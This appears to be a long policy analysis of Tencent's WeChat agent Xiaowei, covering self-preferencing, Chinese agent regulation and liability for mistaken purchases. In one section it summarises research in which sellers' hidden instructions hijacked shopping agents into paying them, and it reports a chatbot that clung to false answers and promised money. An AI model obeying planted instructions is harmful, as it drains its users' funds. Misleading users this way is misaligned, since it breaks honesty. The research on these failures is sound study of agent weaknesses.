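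A matching fee would change Tencent's incentives. WeChat Pay's standard charge to merchants is about 0.6%, or 0.18 yuan on a 30-yuan lunch, so Tencent earns about the same whoever sells the lunch. If Tencent also charged Meituan 3% for orders from Xiaowei and charged a small noodle chain nothing, it would earn 1.08 yuan by sending the order to Meituan and 0.18 yuan by sending it to the chain. Charging every seller the same rate would remove most of the incentive to favor Meituan, though Tencent would still earn more from more expensive lunches.

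Tencent does have a reason to charge something. Every request uses computing power, and Cheng asks whether WeChat, the mini-program operators or the merchants will pay for it. Fu Weigang, head of the SIFL Institute, a Chinese research body, told Cheng that the total cost could become significant if WeChat offered these functions at scale. People who let an agent shop for them also see fewer of WeChat's advertisements. A flat fee per order would cover the costs without rewarding Tencent for choosing one seller over another.

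Tencent can also change the system without asking merchants, who then have to adapt. WeChat's developer changelog records that on 3 July, less than a month after opening the system, Tencent barred 20 functions from the part of a skill that runs behind the chat. They include starting a payment, asking for an address and scanning a code, which merchants must now move to a card or page that the customer can see. This protects customers, and a regulator might well have demanded it, but any merchant that had built its ordering on the June version had to rebuild it.

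### A bowl of noodles, step by step

Suppose a WeChat user types "order me beef noodles for lunch, under 30 yuan", and Meituan, JD.com and a noodle chain with its own mini-program have all joined through the development mode. WeChat's developer documentation describes a latte order in this mode, and a noodle order would work much the same way.

The phone sends the sentence to Tencent's AI servers, which load a skill. The customer in the latte example has already named the shop, but in the noodle order Tencent's system has to pick one of the three before any merchant's software has run. The AI then calls one of the chosen merchant's functions. WeChat downloads the merchant's code to the phone, runs it in a separate environment and identifies the customer. The merchant's server creates the order and returns the details, and the AI has the phone display them on a card.

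When the customer confirms, the merchant's server prepares the payment and WeChat Pay opens. Since July, this step has had to start from a visible card or page. The phone then checks with the merchant that the money has arrived, and the customer sees the result.

| Step | Who decides | How a preference could enter | Evidence it would leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpret the request | Tencent's model | It treats "lunch" as delivery, which rules out a chain that only offers pickup | Tencent's records, if it keeps them |
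| Pick a mini-program | Tencent's system | It favours a partner or a seller that pays a fee | Tencent's records; the other sellers see nothing |
| Find a dish | The chosen merchant | Meituan puts a restaurant that advertises first | Meituan's records |
| Show the order | Tencent and the merchant | The card leaves out a cheaper dish or a coupon | The chat, while it lasts |
| Pay | The customer | WeChat Pay is the default | Payment and order records at both companies |

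Two companies choose for the customer here. If Meituan gets the order, it picks the restaurant, perhaps partly based on advertising. A restaurant owner who gets fewer orders can't tell which company is responsible, and each can blame the other.

A customer's own record of the conversation may not last long. According to the documentation, the conversation stays visible until the session ends, which can happen 30 minutes after the user leaves the AI, or sooner if the phone runs short of memory. The next visit starts a new session. A customer who later suspects that Xiaowei steered them would have a receipt but perhaps no record of what they asked for.

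Tencent has already built part of what an inspector would need. Since 24 June, its developer tools have recorded conversations between the AI and a mini-program's own developers and testers, who can replay them to find faults. With similar access to real orders, officials could replay one request many times with a single detail changed.

For example, an inspector could replay the noodle request 400 times with the sellers' fees in the system and 400 times with the fees removed. Suppose Meituan gets 240 orders in the first set and 200 in the second. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The inspector needs many replays because a language model can answer the same request differently each time.

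This would miss a preference that came from the model's training, because there would be no fee to remove. The inspector could instead swap the sellers' names while leaving prices, ratings and delivery times the same. If the agent ordered from whichever seller carried Meituan's name, the model would be favouring the brand over the offer. Experiments with shopping agents show that this wouldn't prove Tencent intended the preference.

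### How shopping agents choose in experiments

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research simulated a market in which language models played both the customers and the businesses. A typical simulation had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were invented restaurants and home-repair firms. The customer agents searched, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid. The researchers measured how much a customer valued the purchase, minus its price. They tested several models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller open models.

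The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the most suitable businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. In a real market, this would favour companies with fast servers. Meituan could probably answer before a noodle chain that rents basic cloud software, and so win the order even if the chain's noodles were cheaper.

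The Microsoft team also had some businesses cheat, using methods from fake credentials to hidden instructions telling the customer's agent to buy. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these methods. When the cheating businesses used hidden instructions, GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent them all their payments. Tencent has chosen a small model for Xiaowei to save money. The small models did badly in this test, but WeChat's model wasn't among them, and WeChat checks skills before admitting them.

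Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues studied a more ordinary kind of shopping in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose products on a mock shopping page, and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to measure each one's effect separately.

A product's position strongly affected whether the agents bought it, but the best position differed between models. The agents were less likely to buy products labelled as sponsored and more likely to buy those the platform endorsed. Their avoidance of sponsored products is reassuring about advertising only if the label is there. An outside agent on a shopping page sees whatever labels the law makes the shop display, while an in-house agent may get its options from its owner's system without labels. The preference for endorsed products is more worrying,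 because the platform decides what to endorse.

Some models concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored the rest, and a new version could choose quite different ones. A café could lose its orders from Xiaowei because Tencent updated the model, even if no one at Tencent had thought about the café. The researchers also had another AI rewrite sellers' product descriptions to appeal to the buying agent, and some sellers gained significant market share from small changes. A WeChat merchant that writes its own skill description has the same opportunity.

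*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep et al., 2025) similarly found that prices, ratings and persuasive nudges substantially shifted agents' choices on a realistic shopping site, so this kind of bias doesn't seem limited to one mock shop.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which was closer to a real market, 69 employees had Claude buy and sell their own belongings for them, and the agents made 186 deals. In parallel runs, people with a stronger model got better deals, and those with a weaker one generally didn't notice that theirs were worse. Xiaowei's users could face the same disadvantage, because their agent is deliberately modest and they may bargain through it with companies that can afford better ones.

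All of these studies leave out something that would matter on WeChat. The simulated shops had no regular customers or reputations to protect, and no real customer was waiting for an order. Anthropic's volunteers were colleagues trading small items. Several of the models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may be better at resisting tricks or comparing offers. Most importantly, none of the experiments included an agent whose owner earned more from one seller than from another. The studies show how easily an agent's choices can be influenced, but not how far Tencent would influence them or how often customers would object.

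### Agents that work for the user

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar expect agents controlled by the big platforms to increase surveillance, make it harder for users to leave and strengthen companies that are already dominant. They propose "agent advocates" instead, which users would control and which would protect users' choices. This would require public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for connecting agents safely, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting competitors out.

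China already meets part of the first condition, because anyone can download strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. It is much further from meeting the third. An advocate can't order from Taobao or read a WeChat message if Alibaba and Tencent refuse it access, and the owners of about 150 apps have refused access to Doubao.

Doubao isn't a good example of an advocate. ByteDance also owns Douyin, which sells goods, so its assistant has the same kind of conflict of interest as Xiaowei. An advocate in Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar's sense would have to come from a company that sells only the agent, a public body, or a group of users.

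Someone would still have to pay for an independent agent. Tencent can recover Xiaowei's costs from merchants, payments and advertising, and it can bear losses in the meantime. 卫夕指北 calculates that Tencent's new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. An independent agent would probably have to charge its users, and Chinese consumers have been reluctant to pay. When ByteDance introduced paid tiers for Doubao in May, more than 40% of survey respondents said they would stop using it, according to voiceofcontext. Public funding would help, but many users might like a state-funded agent seeing what they buy and whom they write to even less than Tencent seeing it.

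The in-house agent is also safer in some respects. Xiaowei works inside WeChat and can call only the functions that merchants have opened, and payment has to start somewhere the customer can see. An agent that acts for the user across many apps would need access to all of them, so a thief who took it over could reach the user's bank, chats and shopping accounts at once. The six-phone study found that some agents kept such access after finishing a task.

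But Tencent's safeguards don't depend on Tencent owning the agent. Tencent could let an independent agent call the same WeChat functions, with the same visible payment step, and suspend it if it misbehaved. The Honor connection shows that WeChat can take commands from another company's assistant without giving it access to the whole app. This would be harder to arrange for thousands of small agents than for five phone makers, because Tencent would have to check each one, and the extra work would give it another reason to refuse.

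A more modest version of the proposal would leave Xiaowei with Tencent and give Tencent duties to the user. It could require Xiaowei to show two or three sellers when the customer hasn't named one, state any fee Tencent earns from each, and keep the conversation for as long as it keeps the receipt. Customers would lose some convenience and Tencent might lose some income, but neither would have to wait for an independent agent that nobody has yet found a way to pay for.

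## What rules has China written for AI agents?

China's first policy document specifically on AI agents came out on 8 May 2026, a month before WeChat began testing Xiaowei. It does not require an operator to show customers more than one seller, disclose its fees or keep a record of the conversation. Technical guidance on how agents should identify themselves followed later that month, and industry bodies released several pacts between July and November. Regulators can't fine a company for ignoring any of these texts, and none of them requires an app to let in another firm's agent.

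### The Implementation Opinions

CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans economic policy, jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, includes a full English translation. The Opinions define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks autonomously. The definition doesn't depend on who runs the agent, so it covers Xiaowei, the Doubao phone's assistant and software that schedules work in a factory.

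Ten of the document's 38 items deal with safety and governance, while 19 describe uses the agencies want to encourage, such as crop advice and court paperwork. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants new smart devices and agents to pass 70% adoption by 2027, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The three agencies therefore have to supervise agents while also promoting their rapid adoption.

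### Three classes of decision

Item 6 calls for boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about the decisions the agent makes by itself, and they have the final say over them. The agent may not go beyond what the user authorised.

The agencies didn't sort any actual decisions into these classes. Suppose someone asks an agent for a hotel near West Lake in Hangzhou on Friday, for under 400 yuan. Item 6 allows a cautious operator to leave payment to the user, require authorisation before the agent chooses the hotel, and let the agent decide which sites to search. It also allows a less cautious operator to let the agent choose the hotel, on the reasoning that the user can still decline to pay.

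It also does not specify what the user has a right to know. The agent might report only the hotel it picked, or also the cheaper ones it passed over and the commission its operator earns. Only the fuller report would help a user who suspects self-preferencing.

How much a user's final say is worth depends on when they can use it. A user who has to press the payment button can stop a bad booking. But if the agent has already bought a non-refundable room under a standing authorisation, the final say is worth little unless someone is required to cancel the booking free of charge.

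Item 6 mentions the user's authorisation but not the app's, and the agencies did not settle whether an agent needs both. Supporters of outside agents could cite the omission against double authorisation. A platform could answer that item 6 concerns what an agent may decide, not which apps it may enter.

### Where shopping and payment fall

Item 11 divides agents by the risk of what they do.

| | Sensitive sectors and key industries | Lower-risk fields |
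| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples in item 11 | None | Daily entertainment and office work |
| Who decides what agents may do | CAC with the sector's regulator | Mostly the companies |
| Tools | Filing, testing and product recall | Self-assessment, information reporting, platform governance and industry self-regulation |

Shopping appears in neither column. Item 22 lists online shopping and bill payment with navigation and office work as everyday uses that agents should improve, which suggests that shopping belongs in the lower-risk group. Geopolitechs also reads that group as covering consumer uses, though item 11 doesn't use the word "consumer".

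Payment is harder to classify. Finance is an obvious candidate for a sensitive sector, and the national financial regulator issued guidance on AI in banking and insurance in June 2026, according to Merits & Tree. But the finance item in the Opinions concerns agents that work for banks, such as those that detect card fraud, and doesn't mention agents that pay for things on a user's behalf. The most likely result is light rules for choosing a purchase and stricter rules for paying for it. The central bank has already taken a step in that direction through an industry pact.

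If shopping does fall in the lower-risk group, much depends on what "platform governance" means. With mini-programs, Tencent checks other companies' services, but with Xiaowei it would be checking its own. Tencent could also shut out an outside agent and describe that as governing the platform. Self-assessment has a poor record too, as the fake cake shops showed.

The Opinions don't define recall, which is new to this field. For an agent, it would probably mean withdrawing a faulty version or switching off a function for everyone.

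### Did the Opinions become enforceable in July?

The official text of the Opinions has no start date or penalty clause, and most of its verbs are like "encourage", "explore" and "guide". Some secondary notes mistakenly say that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026. CAC's Q&A calls the document a measure for carrying out the State Council's AI policy. When asked about next steps, the CAC official promised supporting policies and monitoring but gave no enforcement date. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls the text "implementation guidelines", and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) describes it as a policy framework.

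Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create penalties, so an "opinions" document cannot.

The July effective date is that of the Interim Measures for AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which CAC and four other agencies issued in April. Merits & Tree lists those measures, but not the Opinions, among the rules that took effect in July.

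| | Implementation Opinions | Interim Measures on humanlike AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issued | 8 May 2026 | April 2026 |
| In force | No start date | 15 July 2026 |
| Cover | Agents in general | Services that imitate a human personality to provide sustained emotional interaction |
| Binding | No | Yes |

The confusion with May's agent policy is understandable because Chinese apps called the characters affected by these measures "agents". Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had let users build companions, tutors and role-playing partners with fixed personalities. Both announced in early July that they would switch these agents off by the 15th, and Tencent had already removed a similar feature from Yuanbao in June, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026). Doubao's users had until 15 October to look at their old data.

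The Interim Measures require anti-addiction systems and identity checks for minors. They exclude customer service bots, workplace assistants and several other kinds of tool, as long as these avoid sustained emotional interaction. An agent that only orders food should fall outside them. An assistant that keeps a lonely user company every evening could fall within them, even if it also recommends products.

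Guidance without penalties can still work in China, as MIIT's 2021 order on blocked links partly did. But that order set a deadline and a test of compliance, and the Opinions set neither.

CAC can also use other laws. In July it reported that a campaign against the abuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to Merits & Tree. NDRC promised to speed up work on a national AI law, according to the same bulletin. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan had also called for such a law, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. That law could include a binding rule on agents, but there is no text yet.

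### Identity codes for agents

The Opinions also asked for technical standards. Two weeks later, on 22 May, SAMR and the national standards body approved the first, a series called Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection (GB/Z 185-2026). MIIT guided the drafting, and more than 70 companies took part. When SAMR presented the series to the press in June, state television described a unified identity system for all agents, which newspaper headlines called "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*).

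The seven parts cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what an agent can do, discovery, interaction between agents, and the use of outside tools. MIIT explains them in *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026). A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, and issues it a unique code and credentials that prove its identity. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration. Two agents must check each other's identity before they interact.

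Take the hotel near West Lake again. Suppose the user's agent and the booking sites all follow the guidance and keep their records.

| Stage | What happens under the guidance | What an auditor could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | The provider verifies the user's agent and issues its code and credentials | Which agent made the booking, and whether its registration was valid that day |
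| Discovery | Booking services publish what they can do, and the agent searches the descriptions | Which services were available, and which ones the search returned |
| Contact | The agent and a booking service check each other's identity | Which service the agent approached, and that neither was an impostor |
| Interaction | The two exchange messages in a set pattern | What the agent asked for and what the service offered |
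| Tool use | The booking service calls the hotel's reservation system in a common format | Which room, dates and price it sent |

An auditor might find, for example, that the search returned four booking services and that the agent contacted only Trip.com. The auditor could then ask the operator why the agent skipped the other three, which a hotel owner who only notices fewer guests wouldn't know to ask. The same pattern over thousands of bookings would be strong evidence of a preference for Trip.com.

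The records wouldn't show why the agent preferred Trip.com, whether its operator earned a commission, or what the user had authorised. MIIT's explanation also sets no period for keeping records, so they will be available only if companies choose to keep them.

Two common kinds of agent could bypass the scheme. Xiaowei can order lunch through a mini-program without an identity code, because it calls software that Tencent already hosts. An agent that operates an app through its screen sends the app only taps, so the app never receives the code.

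An outside agent could gain or lose by showing its code. A bank that recognises a registered agent has less reason to mistake it for a thief. But an app that recognises an agent can also refuse it by name, and the guidance lets the receiving side control access after checking the agent's identity.

Companies don't have to follow the series, which Han Kun lists as "GB/Z", the label for guiding technical documents. GB/Z is weaker than "GB/T", which marks recommended standards, and only "GB" marks mandatory ones. When MIIT writes that agents "shall" authenticate each other, it is describing how the system works for companies that adopt it. The guidance could become binding if a regulator wrote it into a rule or a large platform required it in contracts. The Opinions support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but don't list shopping or payment.

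The infrastructure is also at an early stage. A platform for registering agents and looking up their identities opened on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026). A few days later, Ao Li, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, said that connecting agents across companies was still in technical validation. Ao wants organisations with public credibility to run the shared services. This matters most for discovery, because whoever runs the search decides which hotel services an agent finds first, and a commercial operator could use that position to become another gatekeeper.

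A July 2026 practice guide from the national cybersecurity standards committee covers how to deploy and use agents safely. 私隱專員公署 (2026), Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, turned it into a checklist that tells users, among other things, to get installation files from official channels. The advice is for people who install agents and doesn't address how an agent chooses a shop.

### Pacts on data, payment and cooperation

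The Opinions encouraged industry bodies to write their own rules, and they did so quickly.

| | Data protection pact | Payment pact | Wuzhen convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | July 2026 | 24 August 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Organiser | Internet Society of China | Payment & Clearing Association of China | China Federation of Internet Societies |
| Who takes part | 31 first signatories | The association's members | 20 founding organisations |
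| Subject | Personal data that agents handle | Payments that agents start | Trust, connection, security and user rights |
| Enforcement | No published penalties | Members report to the association before launch | Oversight by industry bodies and the public |

Besides the companies TechNode named, the first signatories of the data protection pact included Meituan and LinkSure, which makes a Wi-Fi app, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). Signatories promised to control risks when they collect, store and process personal data. Officials from MIIT and SAMR attended the launch. The pact adds little pressure, because the Personal Information Protection Law already covers the same activities and carries heavy fines. It may be most useful as an agreement on how the law applies to agents. The same association released a separate pact for mini-programs, which Tencent, Ant Group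 and Baidu signed.

The payment pact is more specific, perhaps because the central bank guided the drafting. Xinhua reports that payment companies should add a "know your agent" procedure to their customer identity checks, agree with users on what an agent may pay for, and limit transactions to protect users' money. A limit of 100 yuan per order, for instance, would let an agent buy lunch but not a flight. Users must be able to turn off agent payments easily.

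Members must also report to the association before they launch payments that an agent starts by itself, and test whether the service is effective, secure and ethical. Under algorithm filing, by contrast, a company can launch first and file afterwards. The payment pact is still self-discipline, but its members need central bank licences to operate, so they have more reason to comply than the signatories of the other pacts.

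One clause, similar to the ban on "choose one of two", says members may not restrict users' choices through exclusive partnerships, forced bundling or low-price subsidies. Read strictly, that could cover an agent that accepts only its owner's payment service, as Xiaowei does with WeChat Pay and Qwen does with Alipay. It could also cover giveaways like Qwen's in February. The association doesn't seem to have applied the clause to anyone yet.

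The Wuzhen convention has the most prominent supporters. CAICT drafted it with Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, Douyin, Baidu, Huawei, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi and others, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). The convention's text and 界面新闻 together name at least 18 of the 20 founders. Neither names Meituan, JD.com, Pinduoduo or Trip.com, so at least two of the four were not founders. All four run services that a shopping agent would want to use, and Meituan had signed the data pact in July. Companies can still join.

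Its eight measures range from building trust systems to spreading the use of agents in industry. On security, the founders promise to assess risks in advance, monitor agents while they run, cut them off when they behave abnormally, and try to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. At the time of the launch, Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun told Science and Technology Daily that Tencent's own system records agents' data access, tool use and task execution from start to finish. If that system covers Xiaowei, inspectors could ask for its records.

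The promise on cooperation is much weaker. Founders will respect each other's legitimate rights, consult as equals and lower barriers between agents "in an orderly way". Tencent and Alibaba signed it three weeks after they appeared on ByteDance's list of companies that had refused the Doubao assistant. A company can consult and then refuse without breaking this promise.

Founders said they would accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. According to a commentary reposted by the news site DoNews, the convention is not binding, and its effect depends on whether companies build the rules into their products. The public can hardly supervise that, because people can see when an agent fails to work in an app but not whether the two companies held serious talks.

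### Which super-app duties carry over

The older laws still apply to agents. Xiaowei answers in generated text and ranks services, so the filing rules for algorithms and for generative AI both apply to it. In July, CAC announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed their filings, according to Merits & Tree. The 2026 texts add ideas to these laws, but most of the additions lack legal force.

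| Issue | Binding rule from the super-app years | What the 2026 texts on agents add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive dealing | Ban on abuse of dominance | A similar promise by payment companies |
| Checking who gets in | Duties to verify developers and merchants | Voluntary identity codes for agents |
| Registration | Filing of algorithms and AI services | Filing for sensitive sectors, with no list of sectors yet |
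| User control | A switch to turn off personalised recommendations | Three classes of decision, the right to know and the final say |
| Faulty services | Removal of apps that break the law | Testing and recall in sensitive sectors |

MIIT's order to open links is missing from the table because it has no real successor. The Opinions favour agents that work across apps, which is what the Doubao phone offered, and item 22 calls for better "cross-application and cross-device" task execution. But item 35 only encourages app companies and device makers to build ecosystems together and find mutually beneficial ways to cooperate, so an app owner that sees no benefit can refuse. Some companies are willing, such as Honor and Alibaba, which announced a partnership on agent devices in July.

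A separate initiative at the Wuzhen conference called for open, non-discriminatory and transparent international standards for connecting agents. CAC had proposed a global initiative on the same subject in July, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*. A non-discriminatory standard would let ByteDance build its agent to the same specification as Tencent's, but it wouldn't require Taobao to accept that agent's requests.

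## Who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong?

The 2026 texts on agents do not settle who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing, so courts will have to work it out from older laws. Under those laws, the customer probably has to accept the purchase and then try to recover the money from the agent's provider. No Chinese court seems to have decided such a case yet.

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a refundable hotel room in Hangzhou for Friday, for under 400 yuan. A booking site's mini-program offers a room for 380 yuan with free cancellation or 330 yuan with no refund. The agent books the 330-yuan rate and pays. On Wednesday the user's client cancels their meeting, and the hotel won't return the money.

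Until Wednesday, the agent's mistake had saved the user 50 yuan. Now it has cost the user 330 yuan, because the right booking would have been fully refunded. Few people would sue over 330 yuan, even though the court fee for such a small claim is only about 50 yuan.

| Party | Who it might be | The user's claim | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent provider | Tencent for Xiaowei, ByteDance for Doubao | Compensation for ignoring the instruction | Showing fault, or that the provider had agreed to act for the user |
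| Super-app | Tencent, for WeChat | Compensation for failing to supervise the merchant | The merchant is genuine and licensed |
| Seller | The hotel and the booking site | Cancelling the contract, or setting aside the no-refund term | The seller may have displayed the term properly |
| Payment company | Tencent's payment arm | Refund of an unauthorised payment | The right payee received the right amount |

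With Xiaowei, one corporate group fills three of these four roles.

### Does the booking bind the user?

If an agent books a nonrefundable hotel room for a user who asked for a refundable one, the booking probably binds the user. Under China's E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party that uses the system. When the law passed in 2018, the typical example was a shop's ordering software, but the wording also covers buyers. The order came from the user's own account, and the hotel could not have known that the user wanted a refundable room.

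The law of agency leads to much the same result. If the provider counted as the user's legal agent, booking the wrong rate would exceed its authority, and the contract normally wouldn't bind the user. But the Civil Code makes an exception when the other side had good reason to believe the provider had that authority. A hotel has good reason when the order comes from a logged-in account with the guest's name and payment attached, so the user would still be bound.

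The user's best option is the rule on serious misunderstanding. Someone who makes a contract under a serious mistake has 90 days after discovering the mistake to ask a court to cancel the contract. In a 2022 interpretation of the Civil Code, the Supreme People's Court extended this rule to cases where a third party relayed a person's wishes incorrectly, which describes the agent's error fairly well. The court's examples of serious mistakes include price, quality and quantity but not refund terms, so a judge would have to decide whether the right to a refund matters as much.

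Even a user who wins might not recover the full 330 yuan. A user who was at fault has to compensate the hotel for its loss, which could be most of the price if the room stayed empty on Friday, but very little if the hotel sold it to someone else. A judge who upheld the booking could still reduce a cancellation charge far above the hotel's actual loss. The seven-day right to return online purchases doesn't help, because it covers goods and a hotel room is a service.

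### The seller's duties

The Civil Code requires a business to draw customers' attention to standard terms that seriously affect them. If the booking site hid the no-refund rule, the user can argue that it never became part of the contract. The E-Commerce Law also requires sellers to let customers correct mistakes before they submit an order.

Lawmakers wrote both duties on the assumption that a person would be reading the page. If the booking site sends "no refund" to the agent and the agent doesn't pass it on, the law doesn't make clear whether the site has informed the customer. The site could reasonably say that it told the software the customer had chosen to use, and the customer could answer that a warning doesn't count if nobody saw it.

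The booking site could also have caused the error. If the function it wrote for WeChat's AI to call accepts a date and a maximum price but has no field for refundable rates, the AI can't pass on that condition, and the site's server may return the cheapest room. Tencent's AI would then also be partly at fault for booking the room without checking it against the request.

### A chatbot's false promise

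The closest decided case is about a promise an AI made to its own user. In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (宋 and 王, 2026), a note by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the chatbot kept insisting it was right after he tried to correct it. The chatbot then promised him 100,000 yuan if the answer proved wrong and invited him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did.

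The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, as Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG notes.

The judges held that the AI's promise of 100,000 yuan didn't bind the company. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't make a binding declaration of its own or act as its provider's agent or representative, and the company had never intended to offer the money. The judges also held that generative AI is a service, so strict liability for defective products didn't apply and the user had to show that the company was at fault.

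They found no fault because, according to Beijing Review's *Can you sue AI for lying?* (2026), the developer had filed its model, completed a safety assessment, taken the measures current technology allowed to keep answers accurate, and explained the service's limits to users.

The judgment probably doesn't let the hotel guest escape the contract. If its reasoning that an AI can't express a company's intention also applied to customers, no purchase by an agent would bind anyone, which would contradict the E-Commerce Law's rule on automated systems. The cases also differ because the guest asked the agent to book a room, while the company never asked its chatbot to promise money.

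The judgment is worse for the guest on the question of fault. If the agent had written "this room is refundable" in the chat, the guest probably couldn't hold the provider to that as a promise. The provider could also point to its filing and its warnings that AI makes mistakes.

Those warnings should count for less when an agent acts than when a chatbot answers. The man in Hangzhou could have checked the campus on the university's website before relying on the answer, but once an agent has paid, it is too late for the guest to check. A *Workers' Daily* commentary reprinted in Beijing Review advises people to verify AI answers through several sources, but a guest who has to read every rate condition gains little from having an agent.

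Liang describes the courts as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy. She also concludes that they expect more care from a provider that has more control and earns more from the service. Tencent may therefore find Xiaowei's mistakes harder to defend if it starts charging merchants for the orders Xiaowei sends them.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion

The Supreme People's Court's Opinion on AI disputes, published on 7 September 2026, does not cover whether a purchase by an agent binds its user. The Opinion is the first set of rules from China's highest court on how judges should handle AI disputes. Its 24 articles guide lower courts within existing law, since China has no AI statute. Articles 3 to 11 cover harm caused with AI, and later parts cover intellectual property, evidence and crime.

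Article 3 makes fault the default. A company is liable without fault, or has to prove that it wasn't at fault, only where a law clearly provides for this. To judge fault, courts consider:

- the setting in which the AI was used
- how autonomous it was
- how transparent the technology and information were
- the possible risks and how far they reached
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
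- how well the user could foresee and control harm from their own wrongful use of AI

The natural reading is that more autonomy means a higher duty of care, though the court does not say so. When an agent pays by itself instead of stopping at the payment page, the customer loses the chance to catch an error, so the provider ought to check the refund terms more carefully. Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in Legal Daily, reads the Opinion similarly for high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, where the provider owes more care but liability still depends on fault. It is unclear whether paying for a hotel counts as a financial use.

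Shen Weixing, who directs Tsinghua University's institute for intelligent rule of law, defended the fault rule in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), saying that companies shouldn't be constantly punished for new technology. But according to People's Court Daily, the members of the court's adjudication committee who reviewed the draft also said that companies can't take profits without responsibility. They also left open the possibility of applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an online service jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was harming someone through the service and did nothing.

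Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, complained in Guangming Daily that the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply. In the hotel booking, for example, if the agent picks the right rate 99 times out of 100, the provider may have taken every reasonable measure, but one guest in 100 still loses 330 yuan.

The Opinion treats some AI as a product, mainly when it runs in a physical object such as a self-driving car. A guest who used the Doubao phone might argue that an agent built into a phone is part of a product. If the argument succeeded, the guest would not have to prove fault. But product liability mostly covers injuries and damage to other property, so it is a poor fit for a wasted booking.

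The rule on assisted driving may be a more useful model. The driver, manufacturer and seller each pay according to their share of responsibility, and Shen explains that they split the loss equally if nobody can work out the shares. If judges applied the same rule to the hotel booking and couldn't tell whether Tencent's AI or the booking site's software had dropped the word "refundable", each company would owe 165 yuan. But the Opinion doesn't extend the rule to purchases.

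### Did the provider agree to act for the user?

The guest may do better with a contract claim. Under the Civil Code's rules on mandate, a contract in which one person handles another's affairs, someone who acts for free has to compensate only for losses they cause intentionally or through gross negligence. But someone who exceeds their instructions has to compensate for the resulting loss, and the Code sets no gross negligence test for that.

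That distinction matters because consumer agents are mostly free. If the provider merely performed the guest's request badly, it can argue that an occasional error isn't gross negligence. If "refundable" limited what the agent could buy, the provider exceeded that limit and owes the 330 yuan.

The provider would reply that it supplied software and never accepted a mandate, and its terms of service probably describe the agent as a tool. The Hangzhou judges' view of generative AI as a service doesn't settle whether there was a mandate, since handling someone's affairs is also a service. Some Chinese scholars already compare using an agent to giving a mandate when they argue that apps should admit agents. They could hardly rely on that comparison to argue for an agent's access to Taobao and then reject it when the agent buys the wrong thing.

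Another practical argument for making the provider pay is that it can bear the losses more easily than guests can. Suppose an agent makes a million bookings, books the wrong rate 1% of the time, and a tenth of those guests later need to cancel. At 330 yuan each, the 1,000 losses come to 330,000 yuan, or 0.33 yuan per booking. The provider could absorb that or insure against it, while each affected guest would otherwise lose 330 yuan. The main objection is that some guests would falsely claim to have asked for a refundable room, but the provider can check those claims against its records.

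### How agents pay now

Most Chinese agents, including Xiaowei, still leave the final approval to the customer. Payments that an agent starts by itself are the harder case.

If the guest pressed the payment button, the payment company has almost certainly met its obligations. The E-Commerce Law requires customers to check the payee and the amount, and here both were right. Whether the guest has a claim against anyone else depends on what the order card showed. If it showed "no refund", the provider can argue that the guest approved the booking. If it showed only the hotel's name and "330 yuan", the guest approved the price without knowing the terms.

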